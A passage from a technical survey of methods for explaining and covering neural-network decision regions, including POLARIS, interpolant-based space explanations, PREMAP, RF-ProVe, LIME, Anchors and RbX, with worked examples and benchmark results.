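The network approves every application in the final triangle, because the polygons describe its behaviour exactly and the triangle lies entirely inside them. Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh call the method "sound but not optimal or complete". It can miss the nearest triangle because step 2 follows a gradient, step 4 stops at a limit and step 5 moves at random. The method therefore aims for the "minimal" result in the paper's title but does not guarantee it. POLARIS may also find nothing when a suitable triangle exists.

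In tests, POLARIS found a stable correction for 85 of 100 rejected mortgage applications. It also found one for 81 of 100 inputs to a network that predicts whether software can prove a theorem quickly, and for 75 of 100 inputs to a network that recognises drawings of a cat.

The distance to a correction is the sum of the changes, each as a fraction of the feature's full range. For mortgages it averaged 0.31, equivalent to lowering the debt-to-income ratio by 19.5 percentage points or raising the credit score by about 170 points. Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh say the corrections are often small enough to act on. But to lower a debt-to-income ratio of 40% by that much, an applicant would have to cut debt payments roughly in half. In the easiest case, lowering the loan-to-value ratio by 0.76 percentage points was enough.

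A mortgage correction took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Most of that time went to setting up the solver problems, which took 60 milliseconds each, compared with 1 millisecond to solve. For one application, two features produced 1,325 connected polygons. Raising the limit on the number of polygons from 100 to 2,000 made the triangle almost nine times larger, but increased the time for that pair of features from 2 minutes to 28. Another application had only 88 polygons, so raising the limit changed nothing.

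Each triangle applies only to applicants who match the original applicant on the remaining 19 features. It has no volume in the full 21-dimensional space, so its coverage of the "approve" region is zero. That is acceptable for advising one person, but the triangle is of little use for understanding the model as a whole.

The triangles are faithful to the network, but most of the applicants the network rejects would have repaid. It flags 90% of the people who default, but only 6% of the people it flags default. In one triangle, the approved applications tended to have a higher interest rate than the original application. Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh suggest that the network learned this from the low-interest loans that failed during the 2007–2009 mortgage crisis.

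### Feature sets and boxes

POLARIS describes how to get a different answer, but a person may instead want to know which facts were enough for the answer the model gave. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee that answer, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a tutorial by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a tiny network whose inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ each range from 0 to 4. The network has hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃), and it answers A if h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and B otherwise. When h₂ is 0, the answer is always A. When h₂ is positive, the condition for A becomes 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂. This inequality also holds whenever h₂ is 0, so it describes the whole region of A, which fills 91.1% of the cube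 of possible inputs.

Suppose a user wants to know why the point (1, 1, 3) gets the answer A. If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, then 6x₁ + 5x₃ is 21, while 4x₂ is at most 16, so x₂ doesn't matter. Neither value is enough by itself, because the sum can fall to 6 if only x₁ = 1 is fixed and to 15 if only x₃ = 3 is fixed, both below 16. The abductive explanation is therefore "A, because x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3". It covers only a line through the cube, and a line has no volume.

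This explanation includes one extra feature to guarantee the answer. Fixing x₃ = 3 alone gives A at 99.87% of the remaining points. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) accept explanations that hold with a chosen probability instead of always. In their example, two features guarantee the answer, but one alone preserves it at 15 of 16 points.

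To find an abductive explanation, a solver usually tries to free the features one after another. It can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass, because features that are irrelevant individually can be critical together, as *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the tiny network, either x₁ or x₃ can vary alone without changing the answer at (1, 1, 3), but the answer becomes B if both fall to zero.

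An *interval explanation* replaces the fixed values with ranges, which gives a box. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) defines a version that starts from an abductive explanation and widens each feature's range as far as possible without changing the model's answer. The size of the box depends on which feature is widened first. Widening x₁ first lets its lower limit drop from 1 to 1/6, but then x₃ has to stay at 3 or above, and the box fills 24.0% of the cube. Widening x₃ first lets its lower limit drop to 2, but then x₁ has to stay at 1 or above, and the box fills 37.5%.

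Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, reduce this effect by widening each range only part of the way, then making a second pass. If each range first widens by half the available distance, starting with x₁ gives a box that fills 28.3% of the cube instead of 24.0%.

They tested both procedures on 12 datasets, using networks with a single hidden layer. The one-pass method took at most about two seconds on average, but its boxes were often very specific. On the five datasets with 13 to 34 features, an average box contained between 1.00 and 1.06 records, including the one it explained. These datasets have at most 569 records each, so even a large box could contain only one record. Still, an explanation that applies to one known case is hard to use as a general rule. The second pass added few records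 to the boxes. Its largest average improvement, 72.6%, was on a dataset of 214 glass samples, where the count rose from 1.46 to 2.52 records.

### From a proof to a region

A box can't express a trade-off such as "a higher x₁ makes up for a lower x₃". Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. A *space explanation* is any logical formula that guarantees the answer for every input that satisfies it. Feature sets and boxes are special cases.

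The method derives the formula from a solver's proof that two groups of statements contradict each other. The first group sets the inputs to the sample's values. The second describes the network and the permitted input ranges, and states that the answer differs from the one the network gave for the sample.

In the tiny network, the second group implies 6x₁ + 5x₃ < 4x₂. Since x₂ is at most 4, the group also implies 6x₁ + 5x₃ < 16. At the sample (1, 1, 3), however, 6x₁ + 5x₃ equals 21, which contradicts the group. The proof uses only this total, so any other input with 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 21 also contradicts the second group, and the network must answer A there too.

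The inequality 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 21 is a *Craig interpolant*, a formula that follows from one of two groups of statements, contradicts the other, and uses only variables that occur in both. Farkas' lemma guarantees that any contradictory set of linear inequalities has a weighted sum that is impossible, such as 21 < 16. The weights in this proof, 6 for x₁ and 5 for x₃, become the coefficients of the explanation.

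Any threshold from 16 to 21 would also work. Labbaf and colleagues call a setting "strong" if it stays close to the sample and "weak" if it moves towards the limit. For this proof, "strong" gives 21, "weak" gives 16, and "mid" gives the midpoint, 18.5. The solver could also find a different proof and therefore a different formula.

| Explanation of the answer A at (1, 1, 3) | Share of the cube | Share of region A covered |
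|---|---|---|
| Feature set: x₁ = 1, x₃ = 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Box, widening x₁ first: x₁ ≥ 1/6, x₃ ≥ 3 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Box, widening x₃ first: x₁ ≥ 1, x₃ ≥ 2 | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Strong interpolant: 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 21 | 54.2% | 59.5% |
| Weak interpolant: 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16 | 73.3% | 80.5% |

All of these shapes lie inside the region, so they differ only in how much of it they omit. Even the weak interpolant omits about a fifth of the region, because this proof allows x₂ to take any value.

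In a larger network, the solver must rule out many combinations of neurons being on or off. The strong, mid and weak settings join the resulting inequalities with "and", so the region is a convex polytope. Labbaf and colleagues also offer a "weaker" setting, which can join the inequalities with "or" and produce a larger region that is not convex.

### Boxes and interpolants on medical data

Labbaf and colleagues compared the methods on a network with 50 hidden neurons that uses 13 features to predict whether a patient's risk of heart attack is high or low. They explained its answers for 303 patients. The averages below use the weak setting for interpolation.

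| Method | Features free to vary | Inequalities | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature set | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Box | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation from the patient's values | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |
| Interpolation from the box | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 s |

Interpolation was faster and let every feature vary, but its formulas had more than five times as many inequalities as the boxes. Many of these inequalities also combine several features, whereas each inequality in a box involves only one.

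The interpolated region doesn't always contain the box. When Labbaf and colleagues compared pairs of explanations for the same patient, each typically included points that the other omitted. Only a region interpolated from the box itself was guaranteed to contain it. The boxes may also be smaller than necessary, because Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own version of the interval method and strictly limited its attempts to widen each range.

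Removing unnecessary inequalities shortens the formulas and can enlarge the region they describe. On the heart-attack network, the most thorough version of this step reduced the weak formulas from 51 inequalities to 6.4 on average, but it took about 8 seconds per patient instead of 0.04. This step exceeded the two-hour limit for the whole dataset on a network with 40 hidden neurons that estimates obesity levels and on one with 200 that classifies handwritten digits.

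Labbaf and colleagues can also restrict an explanation to two features and hold the others at the patient's values. This produces a readable picture, such as a sloping border between high and low risk plotted by age and blood pressure. Like a POLARIS triangle, the picture is valid only for people who match the patient on every other feature.

### Measuring a region by diameter, nearest point and volume

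Most space explanations are too long to read, and they often can't be ranked by checking whether one contains another. *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues) therefore describes the regions with three geometric measurements.

The *maximum diameter* is the longest straight segment inside the region. Leopardi and colleagues estimate it by picking random pairs of points on the surface and keeping the pair that is farthest apart. Because the region is convex, the answer stays the same along the entire segment. In one heart-attack example, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1, the segment satisfies

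$$X_5 = -0.096\,X_1 + 0.24, \qquad 0.3 \le X_1 \le 1,$$

where X₁ is age and X₅ is cholesterol. This is much shorter than the original formula, but it is a line and therefore covers none of the region's volume. Its direction also means little if the region is about equally wide in every direction, so Leopardi and colleagues flag explanations whose diameters hardly vary in length.

The *minimum-norm point* is the point of the region nearest to the origin. In images of white digits on a black background, zero means black, so this point is the darkest image the explanation covers, as measured by distance from the origin. The pixels that remain bright show which parts of the digit the explanation relies on. They form a dense shape in the strong setting but are sparse and blurry in the weak setting. Leopardi and colleagues conclude that the strong explanations are more suitable here, even though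 they cover less.

*Volume* measures how general an explanation is. Leopardi and colleagues estimate it by drawing random points from the input space and counting how many fall inside the region. On the heart-attack network, the regions covered an average of 0.35% of the input space for the weak setting, 0.034% for mid and 0.00077% for strong. Many regions from the strong setting have zero volume because at least one feature stays fixed.

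These percentages look tiny partly because there are 13 features. A box that spans 65% of every feature's range would also fill only about 0.35% of the space. The percentages are shares of the whole input space, and each class occupies only part of that space, so they are not coverage in the sense used here. They also give equal weight to every combination of medical values, including combinations that no patient has. They are more useful for comparing explanations of the same network than for measuring how many patients an explanation describes.

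Small volumes are also hard to estimate. For the mid setting, 100,000 random points would produce only about 34 hits, and the average error was 15%. With ten million points, the error fell to 1% and each estimate took 97 seconds. Combining many proved shapes can cover more of a region while keeping the guarantee (see "Covering the region with many polytopes").

### Larger networks

VeriX, a tool that computes abductive explanations, makes one solver query per pixel, so its running time rose steeply when Labbaf and colleagues enlarged their digit images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. Interpolation needs a single query, and its time stayed fairly stable. Adding layers slowed VeriX moderately but slowed interpolation much more, probably because the general-purpose solver it uses has no optimisations for neural networks.

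Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, address this by fixing neurons in the state they have at the sample, which leaves the solver fewer cases to consider. To keep the guarantee valid for the original network, they add the fixed states to the explanation as conditions. In the tiny network, h₁ is on and h₂ is off at (1, 1, 3). Fixing both gives the condition x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, apart from the negligible case where x₁ and x₃ are both zero. The answer is always A under this condition, which covers 83.3% of the cube, more than the weak interpolant.

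The original interpolation method never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers, under time limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. The new variants explained image classifiers with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons. Fixing every neuron was fastest on medical data and traffic signs but timed out on deeper networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. Another variant, which leaves free only the neurons that switch between the sample and a nearby input with a different answer, was usually the fastest or second fastest.

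On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, under the strong setting, the regions found with all neurons fixed contained every region found by guiding the solver through the unrestricted network. Fixing all neurons confines a region to the sample's linear piece, so the regions from the unrestricted network also lay within that piece. OpenBox finds the whole piece without a solver, so the more general method gained no coverage at that setting. A solver seems worth using mainly when the region spans several pieces or when the aim is a simpler shape inside one.

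The explanations can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input extremely close to the border could in principle be an exception. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues note that proving things reliably about rounded arithmetic is much harder.

For larger networks, researchers usually simplify the calculation. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, run the solver on a simplified version of the network and refine it as needed. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid exact calculation with a method called FAME. It puts a linear upper bound on how far each rival class's score could exceed the predicted class's, then adds up the most that each pixel could contribute. If the total is too small to change the answer, FAME frees a batch of pixels at once.

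This let them explain a ResNet, a deep image classifier, for which exact methods were intractable. The guarantee still holds, but the bounds are conservative, so the explanation may include pixels that aren't needed. The guarantee applies only while the freed pixels stay within a set distance of their original values. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, even ImageNet networks trained to resist small changes may have provably safe regions that span only a few pixels.

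## Covering the region with many polytopes

Even the best-placed convex shape inside a decision region can omit most of it. One convex shape could cover at most two-thirds of the L-shaped region, while two boxes joined by "or" covered all of it. PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds such multi-shape covers for trained networks. A user specifies a box of inputs, an answer and a target coverage such as 90%, and PREMAP returns a set of non-overlapping polytopes that together form an inner or outer approximation of the region.

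OpenBox and POLARIS work with the network's exact linear pieces, and there can be too many of these to list. PREMAP instead replaces the network with linear functions that stay below or above it throughout a box. This is much faster, but it leaves part of the region uncovered.

### What a linear bound costs for one neuron

Suppose a bank's model has one input x between −1 and 3. A single ReLU neuron computes the risk score max(0, x), and the model approves applicants whose score is at most ¼. The "approve" region is the interval from −1 to ¼.

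A linear bound encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. With l = −1 and u = 3, the score is at most ¾(x + 1). This bound is at most ¼ when x ≤ −⅔, so it proves approval only from −1 to −⅔, which is 27% of the region. The region is an interval and therefore convex, so the whole loss comes from the bound. At x = 0, the true score is 0 but the upper line gives ¾.

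Splitting helps because the lines fit more closely on a shorter range. If we cut the range in half at x = 1, the score equals x on the right half, and the model refuses everyone there. On the left half, the upper line drops to ½(x + 1), and coverage rises to 40%. After a second cut at x = 0, the neuron is off to the left of the cut and on to the right, so the bound is exact. The intervals from −1 to 0 and from 0 to ¼ now cover the whole region. Splitting directly into the neuron's "off" and "on" cases gives this result in a single step.

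The final cover has two intervals where one would be enough. PREMAP also keeps the pieces on either side of a cut separate, so its polytope counts can make a region look more complicated than it is.

In the two-neuron network for the L, replacing each neuron with a lower line αz gives the inner bound, a half-plane whose edge passes through the centre of the square. Its area within the square is ½, the maximum for any convex shape inside the L, and one split then produces the two exact boxes. The upper lines give a looser outer bound than convexity requires. It is x + y < 2, which covers the whole square except one corner point, while the convex hull is only x + y ≤ 3/2.

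### From bounds to a cover

For a full network, PREMAP works as follows:

1. It writes the answer as a set of inequalities, one for each rival class that the chosen class must outscore.
2. For each inequality, it carries the straight-line bounds backwards through the layers. This gives one linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the difference in scores anywhere in the box, and another that never falls below it.
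3. It collects the inputs for which all the lower functions are at least zero. These form a polytope inside the region. The upper functions give a polytope that contains the region's part of the box.
4. It tunes the slopes α to enlarge the inner polytope or shrink the outer one. The objective is a smoothed count of sampled points inside the polytope, which lets gradient descent adjust the slopes.
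5. It estimates the missing volume by counting sampled points that get the answer but lie outside the inner polytope. For an outer polytope, it counts the points wrongly included.
6. It takes the part of the box with the largest gap and splits it in two, either by halving one feature's range or by treating an undecided neuron as off in one half and on in the other.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 until it reaches the target coverage or a limit on the number of rounds.

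The first bound can be loose, as in the parking task, where the square has sides of length 2 and lot 1 ends at x₁ = 1. The first lower function for lot 1 against lot 2, −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98, puts the border at x₁ = 0.72 along the bottom of the lot and 0.97 along the top. The first upper function puts it at 1.24 along the bottom and 1.16 along the top.

PREMAP uses sampling to decide where to split and to estimate coverage, since the region's true volume is unknown. The proof that a polytope lies inside the region doesn't depend on sampling. A user can stop at any time and still have a valid cover. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a split never reduces the covered volume, ignoring randomness in how the slopes are tuned.

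### How many polytopes a given coverage takes

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on the parking task, on networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, and on three controllers. Cartpole balances a pole on a cart, Lunarlander lands a spacecraft, and Dubinsrejoin steers an aircraft into formation. They also tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), where the box contains altered versions of one image. The table gives their results for inner approximations. The controller results are for the widest input range they tried.

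| Task | Inputs that vary | Hidden layers | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average of four lots) | 2 | 1 × 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1 s |
| Collision avoidance (average of nine networks) | 3 | 1 × 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 11 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digit, every pixel ± 0.07 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
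| Digit, every pixel ± 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| Digit, any 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 16 | 6 × 100 | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |

The last part of a region takes by far the most polytopes to cover. For the collision-avoidance networks, PREMAP covered 90.8% of the region with 15 polytopes, or about six percentage points each. An exact method covered all of it, but needed 131 polytopes and 106 minutes, so the last 9.2 percentage points took 116 more polytopes. The comparison is rough, because the exact method lists linear pieces and doesn't look for the fewest polytopes that cover the region.

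Dubinsrejoin shows the same pattern. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) ran PREMAP on the same input range with a target of 90% in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. It stopped at 78.7% with 1,002 polytopes. That is 3.7 percentage points more than the run in the table, using 325 more polytopes. Each extra point took about 88 polytopes, compared with nine per point up to 75%.

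The number of inputs alone explains little of the growth in polytopes. Halving each feature's range once would give 2ᵈ parts for d features, which is 256 for eight features and about 10²³⁶ for 784 pixels. PREMAP avoids this by splitting only where the estimated gain is large. Lunarlander has twice as many inputs as Cartpole but needed only about 1.5 times as many polytopes. Dubinsrejoin has the same number of inputs as Lunarlander but needed seven times as many polytopes, probably because its network is four times as wide and its answer involves six inequalities instead of three.

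A larger input range can take many more polytopes to cover. Doubling the range of pole speeds in Cartpole raised the number of polytopes from 25 to 66. For the digit, one polytope covered every possible 3 × 3 patch in the centre, but 678 covered less than half of the correctly classified 4 × 4 patches. Large changes to a few central pixels leave more neurons undecided than small changes to every pixel.

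The number of polytopes also depends on whether the method splits on input features or on neurons. On a narrow range of Cartpole states, PREMAP used 3 polytopes when it split on features and 106 when it split on neurons, for similar coverage. One cut through the inputs can fix the states of many neurons at once. For images with hundreds of pixels, trying every feature takes too much memory, so Zhang and colleagues split on neurons instead.

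*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* introduces PREMAP2, an extension that improves neuron splitting. The original method picks the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly. PREMAP2 favours neurons whose straight-line bounds cause the most error, and it draws new samples when a part has too few. On Cartpole it reached 77.6% coverage with about 16 parts, while the original, when limited to neuron splitting, reached 26.6% in ten minutes. On the narrowest Dubinsrejoin range, PREMAP2 covered only 46.5% with about 1,400 parts, whereas the original had covered 75% with 211 polytopes by splitting on features.

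PREMAP2 also handles convolutional networks, the usual design for images. In tests on traffic sign images where a small patch could take any colours, it reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for an adapted version of the original.

### Fewer boxes without a proof

Marzari and colleagues cover the region with fewer shapes by giving up the guarantee that every input in a shape gets the desired answer. Their method, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs with the network's answers and trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each leaf of a tree is a box, and RF-ProVe keeps the leaves whose sampled inputs all have the desired answer. It then checks that each box contains enough sampled inputs, draws more if necessary, and discards the box if any new input gets a different answer.

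If the network gives the desired answer in less than a fraction R of a box, the chance that n random points all get that answer is below Rⁿ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the check needs at least ln δ / ln R points, which is 1,379 for R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so a few boxes in a large cover may fall short of 99.5%.

On Dubinsrejoin, RF-ProVe covered 90.1% of the region with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and about 0.3% of the covered volume had the wrong answer. At coverage similar to PREMAP's, it needed 22 boxes for Cartpole, about a third of PREMAP's count, and 42 for Lunarlander, under half of PREMAP's count. On collision avoidance, both methods needed 15.

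The boxes are also simpler than PREMAP's polytopes, a difference the counts don't show. The trees are five levels deep, so each box has at most five conditions, each on a single feature. The whole Dubinsrejoin cover has at most 680 conditions. PREMAP's 677 polytopes each have six sloping inequalities with eight coefficients apiece, for a total of about 32,500 coefficients.

Boxes lose this advantage when a region has sloping borders. A single polytope covers the triangle below x + y = 1 exactly, but the best n boxes inside it form a staircase that covers n/(n + 1) of its area. Covering 90% of the triangle takes nine boxes, and covering 99% takes 99. Polytopes have such limits too (see "How much loss is unavoidable").

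### When a cover is too long to read

A cover by boxes is a set of if-then rules, and experiments on such rules suggest how much complexity readers can handle. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), almost every increase in complexity lengthened response times, and extra lines or new concepts slowed people down much more than repeated variables did. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes reasoning about a model's logic as extremely hard when there are many rules and conditions. Rules with sloping inequalities, which combine several variables, are presumably even harder to understand.

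The limit depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone asking about a single input needs only the polytope that contains it. Similarly, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) says rule sets are easy to use partly because a reader can scan for the rule that applies. By that standard, a cover with 66 polytopes can still explain individual Cartpole decisions, because each polytope has only four features and one sloping inequality. At 75% coverage, though, a quarter of the region has no polytope. For a digit, even one polytope is too long to read, because it has nine inequalities with up to 784 coefficients each.

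Understanding the whole region requires reading all the polytopes. Four in the plane are easy to draw, but fifteen over three features would take longer to understand. At around twenty, a cover probably becomes a look-up table rather than an explanation, though that number is a judgement, not a measured threshold. Marzari and colleagues argue that compact covers are easier to interpret, but they support this by counting boxes, not by testing readers. Their 136 boxes are still too many to take in. They also leave out image data because boxes over pixels have little meaning.

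A cover of a few polytopes can be more informative than a yes-or-no proof. Zhang and colleagues used a standard verifier to check whether a Cartpole controller always chose the required action over a range of states. The result was no. PREMAP returned two polytopes that covered 94.9% of the states in which the controller chose that action.

One percentage can summarize a cover with many polytopes. In a Cartpole scenario where the correct action is to push left, PREMAP used 11 polytopes to check that the controller does so in at least 90% of the states. The equivalent check for Lunarlander took 120. Estimating the volume by sampling can't prove such a percentage, so the algorithm in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) computes the exact volume before it confirms the claim. Each state counts equally toward the percentage, although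 PREMAP2 lets users weight states differently.

For images, PREMAP2 presents its explanations as maps. It places a 4 × 4 patch at each position on a grid and estimates the share of possible patches that leave the answer unchanged. It estimates this share by sampling, so the map doesn't need a cover of polytopes. In about a fifth of the explanations in one test, no patch changed the answer, and the map was blank. PREMAP2 then used the time needed to build a cover instead, since covers take longer to build where the network is more non-linear. With this addition, the maps located the relevant part of an image almost as well as SHAP, the best of the three standard explanation methods tested.

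Some covers are used only by a program. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to mark the states from which a controller will stay safe. It uses boxes from an ensemble of trees to locate states where the safety claim fails, samples from those boxes, checks each sample exactly, and retrains the network on the failures. A separate solver then attempts the safety proof. There can be many boxes because no person has to read them, and they can be inexact because including some harmless states only makes the sampling less efficient.

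## Shapes fitted to queries around one input

Proofs about a decision region require the network's weights. An outside auditor, or a customer using a model through an online service, can usually only submit inputs and see the outputs. Several methods build a shape from such queries alone. They work for any kind of model, but their shapes lack the guarantee described under "One convex shape proved to lie inside the region", because the model's output can change between the sampled points.

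A small example shows how the methods differ. A bank's model multiplies two features, x and y, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and refuses every applicant whose score xy is below ¼. The "refuse" region is a curved version of the L and fills 59.7% of the square. It is not convex, but the "approve" region is. The decision to explain is the refusal of an applicant with x = 0.3 and y = 0.6, whose score is 0.18. The model would approve this applicant if x alone rose by about 0.117, or if y alone rose by about 0.233.

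### A half-space from weighted samples

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes these steps:

1. It creates random variations z of the input x. For a text it deletes words, and for an image it greys out patches.
2. It asks the model for its output f(z), usually the probability of one class.
3. It weights each variation by its closeness to the input, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
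4. It picks at most K features with Lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fits their weights by least squares.

The fitted linear function g approximately solves

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero weights.}$$

LIME shows the user the weights of g, the linear model it fits around the input. Setting g equal to the model's cut-off gives the boundary of a half-space. In 2016, using 5,000 variations of the input, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees.

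In the bank example, with both features kept, the fit has an exact solution. If the variations cover the square evenly, the best linear function is

$$g(x,y) = m_y\,x + m_x\,y - m_x m_y ,$$

where m_x and m_y are the weighted averages of x and y over the variations. In a very narrow neighbourhood, these averages are the applicant's own values, so g = 0.6x + 0.3y − 0.18, and the half-plane's edge is the line 2x + y = 1.43. It gives both single-feature changes correctly, because the score is linear when only one feature moves. Farther away it fails. At (0.9, 0.1) the half-plane says "approve", but the model's score is 0.09.

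Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) raised the same problem in *LEMNA* for classifiers that detect malware. When a border is straight only over a tiny area, many of the variations fall outside that area and make the fitted line less accurate. *LEMNA* fits a mixture of several linear models instead.

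### A rule with a sampled precision

A LIME user can't tell how far from the input the weights still apply. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the half-space with an if-then rule, whose conditions state where it applies. For a rule A, they define

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr\big[f(z)=f(x)\,\big|\,z \text{ satisfies } A\big], \qquad \text{cov}(A)=\Pr\big[z \text{ satisfies } A\big],$$

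where z is again a random variation of the input. Among the rules whose precision is at least τ with high confidence, the method looks for the one with the highest coverage. They set τ to 95%. Their coverage is a share of all variations, not of the decision region.

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything. In each round it extends the current rules by one condition that holds for the input, samples variations that satisfy each candidate, and keeps the ten candidates with the highest precision. The KL-LUCB algorithm saves queries by sampling most from the candidates that are hardest to rank. A rule qualifies once the lower confidence limit on its precision exceeds τ. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of the method for text, the default implementation looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage can require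 a lot of computation.

Suppose the conditions available for the bank's applicant are x ≤ 0.4 and y ≤ 0.6. The model refuses 91.9% of applicants who satisfy the condition on x and 78.1% of those who satisfy the condition on y. With τ at 90%, the search stops at "refuse if x ≤ 0.4". With τ at 95%, it adds y ≤ 0.6. Precision then rises to 100%, because the score in this box never exceeds 0.24, but the rule covers only 24% of applicants instead of 40%.

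Adding a condition to a rule can lower its precision, although *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, describes precision as rising gradually as conditions accumulate. If the bank cuts each feature into quarters, the applicant's conditions are ¼ < x ≤ ½ and ½ < y ≤ ¾. The condition on x alone has a precision of 69.3%, and adding the condition on y lowers it to 62.2% because the border runs through the resulting cell. No rule reaches 95% until the bank makes finer cuts.

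Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with three kinds of model on three tables of personal data. Averaged over explanations, the rules were right for 93.4% to 99.7% of the unseen cases they applied to. LIME's weights, applied to every unseen case, were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. But the average anchor applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of cases.

They also asked 26 students to predict a model's answers, with the option of saying "I don't know". After seeing one explanation of an income model, students with an anchor answered 43% of the cases and got all of them right, while students with LIME answered 89% and got 68% of those right. After a second explanation, precision was similar (87% with anchors and 90% with LIME), but anchor users still took less than a third as long per prediction as LIME users.

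Near the model's decision boundary, an anchor can have so many conditions that it describes only one person. For a man whom the model placed in the higher income class with a probability of 57%, the anchor used nine of his twelve features.

### A polytope that excludes different predictions

Lemhadri, Li and Hastie (2022), in *RbX*, build a polytope around the input. The user first states which outputs count as close to the model's output for that input, such as all those on the same side of the cut-off. RbX also needs a set of realistic inputs, called context points, and proceeds as follows:

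1. It rescales the features so that each has a standard deviation of 1.
2. It takes every context point whose output is not close and slides it along a straight line towards the input until it reaches the border of the close region.
3. It picks the border point b nearest to the input and estimates the gradient v of the model's output there by changing each feature slightly.
4. It adds a facet through b at right angles to v. The facet's inequality is v · x ≤ v · b, or the reverse, whichever keeps the input inside.
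5. It discards all border points on or beyond the facet, then returns to step 3. It stops when no border points remain or the number of facets reaches a limit.

The *escape distance* of a feature is how far that feature alone can change before the input leaves the polytope. A short distance means the output is sensitive to the feature. If a feature never affects the output, its component of every gradient is zero, so its escape distance is infinite.

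For the bank's applicant, the nearest border point is (0.385, 0.650), and the facet there is the tangent line 1.69x + y = 1.30. Because the "approve" region is convex, all of it lies beyond this tangent, so RbX stops after one facet. The escape distances are 0.114 for x and 0.193 for y. Both are shorter than the true distances because the tangent lies on the applicant's side of the curve.

For an approved applicant, by contrast, the region is convex with a curved border, so each tangent touches the border at one point and leaves every other border point inside. RbX then adds roughly one facet per context point until it reaches its limit. Since it starts with the nearest points, a low limit crowds the facets on one side. Lemhadri and colleagues illustrate RbX with a more favourable region, consisting of the points where the product of two features lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Four facets form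 a diamond around the origin, with escape distances of about 1.4.

The table compares the results for the refused applicant. The percentages for inclusion and omission are shares of the whole square.

| Surrogate for "refuse" | Wrongly included | Omitted | Share of region covered | Rise in x alone to leave | Rise in y alone to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.117 | 0.233 |
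| LIME, very narrow: 2x + y < 1.43 | 0.1% | 13.1% | 78.0% | 0.117 | 0.233 |
| LIME, unlimited width: x + y < 1 | 0% | 9.7% | 83.8% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Anchor, τ = 90%: x ≤ 0.4 | 3.2% | 22.9% | 61.6% | 0.100 | never |
| Anchor, τ = 95%: x ≤ 0.4, y ≤ 0.6 | 0% | 35.7% | 40.2% | 0.100 | 0 |
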